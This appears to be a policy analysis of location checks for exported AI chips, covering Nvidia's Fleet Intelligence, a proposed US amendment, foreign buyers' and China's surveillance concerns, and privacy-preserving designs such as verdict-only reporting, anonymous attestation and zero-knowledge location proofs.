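Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence product could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The claim that location checks are "infeasible" is therefore hard to defend, at least for country-level checks far from a border.

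It is fairer to call the location checks untested, because nobody has published the errors of a check that times signed replies from AI chips in known places. If these pings turned out not to work well enough, Commerce could require site audits instead, which nobody considers technically impossible. The remaining dispute is mostly about cost and reliability.

### New weaknesses in chips and servers

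The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers could exploit a location mechanism. But the CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would use attestation functions already built into modern GPUs, and that the software could not read what a chip was computing or monitor its workload.

That is a good answer for the chip itself, because asking it to sign another random number gives an attacker no new key. It is less complete for everything around the chip, since operators would have to run extra software on their servers and let messages from landmarks through their firewalls, and somebody would have to store the results.

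Whether a location check reveals anything about workloads also depends on the software used. A ping alone carries no information about the computation, but an operator that had to install Fleet Intelligence just to prove its location would by default also share telemetry, which could reveal its training runs.

Attackers could target widely used monitoring software because, by slipping malicious code into an update, they could reach the servers of many operators at once. Nvidia publishes the agent's code, which makes such tampering easier to notice but does not rule it out.

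The June amendment would require Commerce to analyze whether new mechanisms might introduce vulnerabilities, but only in its assessments of later enhancements. The first assessment would be due two years after enactment, about a year after the final rule for the initial checks. Before that rule, Commerce would have to consult cybersecurity experts and follow security best practices. It would make sense to do the vulnerability analysis then, and the amendment does not prevent it.

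Critics also compare location checks with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and whose keys government agencies would have held. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper Chip was meant to give the government access to private communications, whereas location checks would be an open process controlled by the companies, which would notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

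The first part of the reply is sound, but the second conflicts with the June amendment, under which Commerce could require a report whenever a mechanism failed to clear a chip, and could record the location and end user of chips that passed.

### What foreign buyers may suspect

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asks whether measures like those in the act would preserve global trust in US technology. Buyers have some reason for suspicion, because US authorities have already hidden trackers in some shipments, as Reason recounts. A Malaysian company may not see much difference between a hidden tracker and mandatory software that reports to an American supplier.

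There is little public evidence of how buyers will react. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new US rules could result in "vilifying an entire region" and complained that customers who had passed background checks now faced another compliance requirement. This supports Hoefer's argument that the burden would fall mainly on lawful companies.

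But Rudometkin did not object to the tracking, and said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval to sell chips. He is one seller, and his customers may feel differently about software that runs on their own machines.

Tao Burga responds to the trust problem by arguing that buyers would get something in return. He told Semiconductor Engineering that, with verification, the United States could ship more chips to "semi-trusted" countries without the chips ending up in hostile ones. Under the June amendment, Commerce's first report to Congress would have to include any recommendations for loosening export rules for countries whose chips had security mechanisms.

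So far, restrictions on operators in Southeast Asia have come before any benefits. The new license requirements took effect on November 19, and Nvidia announced its tracking requirement 11 days later. Neither came with a promise of easier access for operators that pass location checks.

Some buyers could turn to non-American chips whose location nobody checks. The June amendment would have Commerce assess the competitiveness of foreign chips every year. Commerce could waive the act's requirements, but only after buyers had already found alternatives, because the conditions for a waiver include a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the checks and a finding that other export-control powers had not dealt with the problem.

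### China's summons over the H20

China officially raised the surveillance objection before any location requirement existed. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and asked Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors," hidden ways for outsiders to get into a system.

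Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in a blog post that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. He distinguished these from optional software that the user controls, such as tools for monitoring a chip's performance.

No public evidence shows that the H20 contained a tracking function or a kill switch. But Reber's distinction has become harder to apply, because the Fleet Intelligence agent will no longer be optional for non-US neoclouds, although operators can still inspect and control it.

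Washington's proposals gave Beijing more reason to suspect remote shutdown than the chip itself did. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. The June amendment moves away from blocking startup, but it does not forbid kill switches.

China probably had mixed motives, since it also wants its companies to buy domestic chips. It has also held back large-scale imports of the H200, so a more private location check alone would be unlikely to reopen the Chinese market.

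China would still have a legitimate interest in how precise the checks were. The US government would learn almost nothing new by confirming that an H200 licensed for Shanghai was still in China, but a record of which building each licensed chip was in would give it a partial map of Chinese data centers. BIS might want that map to catch resales within China.

### Privacy and data-localization laws

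Some countries require certain data to stay within their borders. The June amendment would require Commerce's proposed regulations to explain how the checks could work in countries with such data-localization laws or with data-privacy laws, "providing flexibility if such laws require novel or flexible approaches." The clause does not exempt those countries or require Commerce to get their governments' consent.

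Privacy laws may be the smaller obstacle. A chip's serial number is not ordinarily information about a person. An administrator's name is, and European courts have treated internet addresses as personal data in some circumstances. A check could avoid collecting most personal data by leaving out account information and using addresses that belong to the company.

Data-localization laws and related limits on foreign investigations could be harder to satisfy. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese operator might therefore break Chinese law by sending BIS an inventory that its US export license requires. A site audit might not avoid the conflict, because the auditor's report would also have to leave the country.

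An operator whose chip answers a ping might not be transferring any stored data, because the landmark server outside the country measures the response time itself. But the chip does send its signed identity, and a government that wanted to stop the check could treat that as a transfer. Commerce would probably have to settle this country by country.

The amendment would also require Commerce to consult privacy experts and align the mechanisms with privacy best practices. It would support research into sharing information about chips while protecting confidential intellectual property. None of these provisions limits how long Commerce may keep a location record or gives an operator a way to correct a wrong one.

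## Designing a check that reveals less

A location check can expose only the data it collects and keeps. A country-level check needs a chip's signed reply and the reply's timing only briefly, and almost nothing afterward, so its designers could remove most of the data that exposes operators. Each removal would also make some investigations harder.

### Reporting only a verdict

A landmark server has to measure a chip's reply time, but BIS needs to know only whether the chip passed, replied too slowly or did not reply. If the landmark then deletes the time without anyone converting it into coordinates, someone who stole the results would learn little more than which chips were outside China.

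The verdict should not name the landmark, because a pass from a landmark in Hanoi places the chip near Hanoi. *Where Have You Been?* (2011) deals with the same problem in a system that proves where a mobile phone has been. A city block's server sends its signed statement to a citywide server, which checks the statement and signs it again under its own name. A server for all of Southeast Asia could do the same with verdicts from the region's landmarks.

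A chip could also hide its exact distance from the landmark by waiting before it replies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests adding delay until the reply barely proves that the chip is in the expected region. A chip in Kuala Lumpur that could answer a local landmark in 3 milliseconds might wait another 4. The reply would then show that the chip is within 700 kilometers of the landmark instead of 300, which still rules out China and Myanmar. But the wait leaves less time for network congestion, and a chip in Hanoi, which must reply within 1.4 milliseconds, has no time to add a delay.

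The same proposal describes a chip that times its own pings to the landmark. The chip would send the pings, perhaps anonymously, and then sign a statement that it is in an allowable area, without revealing even a rough position. A smuggler who could slow the chip's clock could make a distant landmark look close, so the proposal puts the AI chip and an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which would require new hardware.

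Deleting the times has a drawback too. Investigators could no longer notice that a chip's usual reply had slowed from 3 milliseconds to 40, or recalculate old verdicts if a landmark turned out not to be at its registered location. Pinging the chips again would show only where they are now.

A cryptographic commitment could preserve this evidence without disclosing it. The landmark hashes the reply time together with a long random number, keeps only the hash, and gives the operator the time and the random number. Nobody can work out the time from the hash, and the operator cannot later claim a different time because the hash would not match.

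*Where Have You Been?* uses commitments to a phone's location at several levels of precision, from the city to the exact position, so that the phone's owner can reveal one level to an auditor and keep the others hidden. An operator accused of moving chips in March could likewise open only that month's records. Because an operator could falsely claim to have lost the random numbers needed to open a record, investigators should treat any record the operator cannot open as missing.

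### Keeping telemetry out

A location check needs a small program that passes the landmark's random number to the chip and returns the chip's signature. If that program were separate from Fleet Intelligence, an operator could prove where its chips were without sending Nvidia the power readings that might reveal a training run.

Without a chip's temperature readings, investigators would lose a little corroboration. If the readings kept arriving while the chip's pings failed, the fault would probably be in the connection to the landmark, but a smuggler could fake the readings.

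Separating the location check from the telemetry is more a commercial problem than a technical one. Nvidia could let overseas neoclouds run Fleet Intelligence with the telemetry turned off, or Commerce could write its rule to accept any program that returns a properly timed signature.

### Dividing what each body knows

If a company timed the replies and a separate body kept the ownership register, a thief would have to break into both to connect an operator with its reply times. *Internet Location Verification* (2018) describes earlier systems for phones and other devices that split up information this way. VeriPlace spreads a user's identifying credentials across several entities, and Zerosquare stores information about users separately from their locations.

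For AI chips, the register holder would send the timing company a list of chip identities. The company would return the ones that failed, and the register holder would look up whom to call.

The separation would be incomplete, however, because the timing company sees each server's internet address. Large operators often have their own blocks of addresses, which anyone can look up. Smaller operators that use an internet provider's addresses would be harder to identify.

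Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could periodically ask exporters or end users to ping the nearest landmark themselves. The timing company would then not need a standing list of addresses, and operators would not have to let outside messages through their firewalls. The company would still see the address that each reply came from, so it would also have to delete those addresses.

Dividing the records protects operators better against thieves and competitors than against governments. If both bodies were subject to US law, a court or Congress could demand both halves. The division would also slow investigations, since neither body could see the whole case on its own.

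### Sampling and deleting

Checking a random sample of chips each day would produce fewer records. If ten of 1,000 chips were missing, an inspector who checked a random 50 once would probably miss the loss, but a landmark that pinged a new random 50 every day would have about a 97% chance of detecting it within a week. If only one chip were missing, the chance of detecting it within 30 days would be about 79%.

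Sampling makes more sense for audits and return requests, which take operators' time, than for pings, which take almost no effort. Sampling also gives a smuggler more time before anyone notices. A better way to keep fewer records is to ping every chip often and store only the date it last passed.

In the invented registry of 20,000 chips, a competitor could use the dated replies to reconstruct a year of expansions, a move to Jakarta and a two-day outage. If the registry kept only each chip's latest pass, a file stolen at the end of December would show only that 20,000 chips had passed that day. An investigator would still have the most useful date, which is when a missing chip last passed. But the investigator could not see, for example, that some chips stopped replying just before every audit. The registry should therefore keep a record of each failure until someone has resolved it.

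Operators would have to trust that the deletion had happened, since nobody can prove that no copy exists. Someone with authority could also order a company to keep records it had scheduled for deletion. Senator Scott, for example, promised to demand that Nvidia preserve every related document.

### Asking for an address only after a failure

Most chips should never need to prove which building they are in. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay measurements as a first line of detection and turning to video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong, an approach close to CSET's. A check could become more intrusive in steps:

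1. The nearest landmark pings the chip. A fast reply ends the check.
2. If the reply is slow or missing, landmarks on other networks try for several days.
3. The operator explains the failure and opens its sealed reply times.
4. The operator gives the address and shows the chip to an auditor over live video, who chooses what the camera looks at.
5. Inspectors visit the site.

In the earlier example of 100 data centers, BIS would ask fewer than two lawful sites a year for an address if it waited for a week of failures, and about one every six or seven years if it waited for 30 days of failures.

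The drawback is that BIS would have to ask a suspect for the address, and a shell company might already have disappeared. To avoid relying on the suspect, each operator could encrypt its address when it registers its chips and leave the key with an independent body, which would release it only after a failed check. An operator could still register a false address.

Operators in border areas would benefit least, because a chip in Lang Son fails every ping and would go straight to the later steps. Stepwise checks also don't detect hidden owners, because their chips pass.

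### Anonymous replies from genuine chips

The choices so far mostly limit what data people keep, but in a standard ping the chip still identifies itself to the landmark. In O'Gara and colleagues' design, for example, the landmark checks a signature made with a key unique to that chip.

A group signature would remove the device's identity from the check. Each device in the group has its own private key, but a single public key verifies all their signatures, so the verifier learns that some member of the group signed but not which one. *Protecting Privacy in Federated Time Series Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a diabetes study that accepts data only from genuine glucose meters, without learning which patient each reading came from.

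A version called direct anonymous attestation is part of the standard for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), security chips in many computers. Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Scrappy*, use it to stop people from flooding websites with requests. Applied to AI chips, it would work as follows:

1. Nvidia, as the group's manager, creates a group public key and a matching private key.
2. Each chip generates its own key pair and sends Nvidia the public half, along with the certificate that proves it is a genuine chip.
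3. Nvidia confirms that the certificate is valid and that it has not already admitted that chip. It then issues a credential, encrypted so that only that chip can read it.
4. When a landmark sends a random number, the chip signs it using its private key and the credential.
5. The landmark verifies the signature with the group public key and times the reply.

Nvidia would see each chip's identity when it joined, but neither Nvidia nor the landmark could tell which chip had made a particular signature.

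Anonymity is a serious problem for an export check, whose purpose is to find missing chips, because a thousand anonymous replies could all come from one chip. Direct anonymous attestation has a partial remedy, which Akama and colleagues use to limit requests. Part of each signature depends only on the chip's key and a label that the verifier supplies. If the label is the date, a chip that answers twice in one day produces the same value, but nobody can connect its answers on different days.

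A landmark network could therefore count distinct chips. The count might show that 993,000 of a million chips had answered that day, but not which operators had the other 7,000. If Nvidia made a separate group for each operator, the count would show that a particular operator was 500 chips short. But each reply would then reveal its operator to the landmark, and Nvidia would have to move chips between groups whenever someone resold them.

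Some group signatures let a trusted party identify the signer. *CACTI* (2020) describes this step, called opening, and mentions that Intel uses a group signature scheme to attest its secure enclaves. But opening only identifies chips that answered, so to find 500 missing chips at a site that should have 10,000, the trusted party would have to identify the 9,500 that answered and work out which were missing by elimination. It would be simpler to let chips answer anonymously until a site's count fell short, and then require replies from that site that identify each chip.

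Stolen keys are a greater danger in an anonymous scheme. If smugglers extracted a key from one chip, a computer near the landmark could use it to answer checks. In an anonymous scheme without daily labels, that computer could answer for any number of missing chips, rather than only the chip the key came from, as with ordinary attestation. Tee and Happel propose fingerprints that would not depend on a key, but these identify each chip, so they cannot be anonymous.

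Excluding a known smuggled chip would also be difficult. In the scheme that Akama and colleagues describe, the manager revokes a device by adding its private key to a public list, and a smuggler would be unlikely to hand over that key. Nvidia could instead make credentials expire every few months and refuse to renew them for missing chips.

Speed is another obstacle. Akama and colleagues report that their whole exchange transfers 679 bytes and takes 0.32 seconds. That is quick for a website but too slow for locating a chip, which could be anywhere on Earth if it took that long to answer a landmark. The chip would have to send a simpler, faster reply first, then an anonymous signature linked to it. The scheme would also need to stay secure for as long as the chips were in use. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) mentions research on versions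 that could resist quantum computers.

No AI chip appears to support anonymous attestation. Many servers that hold AI chips have a TPM that could support it, but it would prove only that the server was genuine. A smuggler could remove the GPUs and leave the rest of the server running in Malaysia.

### Proving a region without showing the point

According to *Blockchain Based Zero-Knowledge Proof of Location in IoT* (2024), a zero-knowledge proof needs three properties: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns only whether the statement is true.

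*Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs*, by Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues, applies this to location. It uses a public grid, developed by Uber, that covers the Earth in hexagons of 16 sizes. The prover's computer takes a secret latitude and longitude, works out which hexagon they fall in, and produces a proof that it did so correctly. The verifier receives the hexagon and the proof but not the coordinates. The prover decides how much to reveal by choosing the size of the hexagon.

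| Method | Where it ran | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous attestation, Akama and colleagues | TPM, security token or phone | 0.32 seconds for the whole exchange |
| Location proof, Ernstberger and colleagues | Small cloud server | 0.26 to 0.32 seconds to make, about 1.5 milliseconds to check |
| The same | Mid-range phone | 0.26 to 0.33 seconds to make |
| Proximity proof, *Search-Bound Proximity Proofs* (2026) | Phones | 42 to 125 milliseconds to make |

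The 0.3 seconds would not matter, because the operator would make the proof after the landmark had finished timing. The server's main processor could do this, so the AI chip would not need to support it. At this speed, one small server could make a location proof for each of the 20,000 chips in the invented fleet in under two hours, and a verifier could check them all in about half a minute.

Hexagons do not follow borders, though. The 122 largest cells average about 4 million square kilometers, so one could include both Vietnam and part of China. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) includes a program that proves whether a hidden point is inside or outside a polygon, and that polygon could be a country's outline.

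A detailed zone outline makes the proof slower. In *Spatial Discretization for Fine-Grain Zone Checks with STARKs*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried replacing the geometry with a table. They divided a 2-kilometer square of Beijing, containing 1,052 zones such as parks and buildings, into grid cells. With 32 cells on each side, a table that stored distances to the nearest boundary gave fully correct answers for about 70% of test points. A table that stored only whether each cell was mostly inside or outside a zone did so for about 12%. Finer grids were more accurate, but proving time grew rapidly.

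This test was harder than a border check because an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every zone the program checked. The errors still matter because they occur near boundaries. A checker could draw the forbidden area a few kilometers larger than China, so that an error would cause a lawful chip to fail rather than a smuggled one to pass.

A more basic weakness is that the proof shows the calculation was done correctly, but not that the coordinates were true. An operator whose chip was in Shenzhen could enter the coordinates of Kuala Lumpur and get a valid proof. Ernstberger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest three sources of trustworthy coordinates: networks such as Apple's "Find My," signed satellite signals, and location services whose answers a third party has witnessed. Proving that a satellite signature was valid would take about 160 times as much computation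 as their location proof. Even then, an accomplice could receive the signal in Malaysia and forward it to Shenzhen, a problem they call unsolved.

For AI chips, the natural source is a signed statement from the landmark. An operator could prove to BIS that an accredited landmark had timed its chip below the limit, without revealing which landmark or the measured time. BIS would learn no more from this proof than from a verdict re-signed by a regional server, and the server approach is much simpler to build. The proof is worth the trouble only if operators do not trust the regional server.

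Neither arrangement hides anything from the landmark. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a protocol and lists export control of GPUs as a possible use. The verifiers send a stream of challenges that covers every place where the device might be. The device sends encrypted answers to the challenges for its true position and encrypted dummy messages for all the others, so the verifiers receive the same pattern of messages wherever it is. It commits to the encryption key at the start, and later gives a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden answers place it in the permitted region.

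An operator could use the method to keep a sealed daily record of its chips' locations and prove something about a past date only if a check failed. But the method is theoretical: it assumes perfectly synchronized clocks and instant computation, and it protects the device only from verifiers who follow the rules. A dishonest verifier could send a challenge to only one place and see whether anything responded.

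Girish and colleagues also show why the chip's key matters. A check that only times ordinary messages is secure against a single cheater. But several cheaters working together can defeat any such system that does not rely on trusted hardware or another special assumption, because one can answer from the right place on another's behalf. Smugglers do work together, so the security of an ordinary ping depends on the key, which prevents an accomplice near the landmark from signing for a chip in China.

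### Three designs for the same fleet

Consider again the operator with 12,000 B200s in Johor, 6,000 in Cyberjaya and 2,000 in Jakarta, under three designs:

- With vendor telemetry, the operator runs Fleet Intelligence at its default settings and Nvidia keeps the data for a year.
- With verdict-only checks, a certified company pings every chip daily and keeps only the latest pass. A separate body holds the ownership register, with no addresses.
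- With a full registry, one body keeps every chip's owner, address and dated replies.

The last design goes beyond CSET's proposal, which would give one body each chip's intended location but does not call for a permanent record of replies.

| Event | Vendor telemetry | Verdict-only checks | Full registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 chips leave Cyberjaya and run in Shenzhen | Probably detects it, but a proxy might hide it | Detects it | Detects it |
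| 96 new chips go to China without ever being switched on | Detects it only if Nvidia compares sales with enrollments | Detects it if every chip has a deadline for its first reply | Detects it with the same deadline |
| 1,000 chips move from Cyberjaya to Jakarta, unreported | Probably detects it | Misses it | Detects it |
| A Chinese company secretly buys the operator | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, but lists an owner and addresses to investigate |
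| A Chinese customer rents 512 chips | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it without rental logs |
| Records after a year | About 1.3 billion telemetry exports | 20,000 dates, plus unresolved failures | About 7.3 million dated replies |
| What a thief could learn | Approximate sites, outages and probably large training runs | Which chips exist and when each last passed | Addresses, expansions, moves and outages |

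The full registry detects no more chips in China than the verdict-only design. It does reveal the unreported move to Jakarta, which might break a license but would not put the chips in a destination of concern. BIS could also investigate the Shenzhen case faster with the full registry, because it would already have the Cyberjaya address. In the verdict-only design, BIS would have to ask for the address or have the independent body release its key.

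Of the three, only vendor telemetry is in use. It collects the most data and is the easiest for a smuggler to mislead, at least until Nvidia shows that it times signed replies. The verdict-only design would need a certified company, a network of landmarks and a program that makes the chip sign while the landmark's clock is running. None of these requires new cryptography, but someone would have to test them together first.
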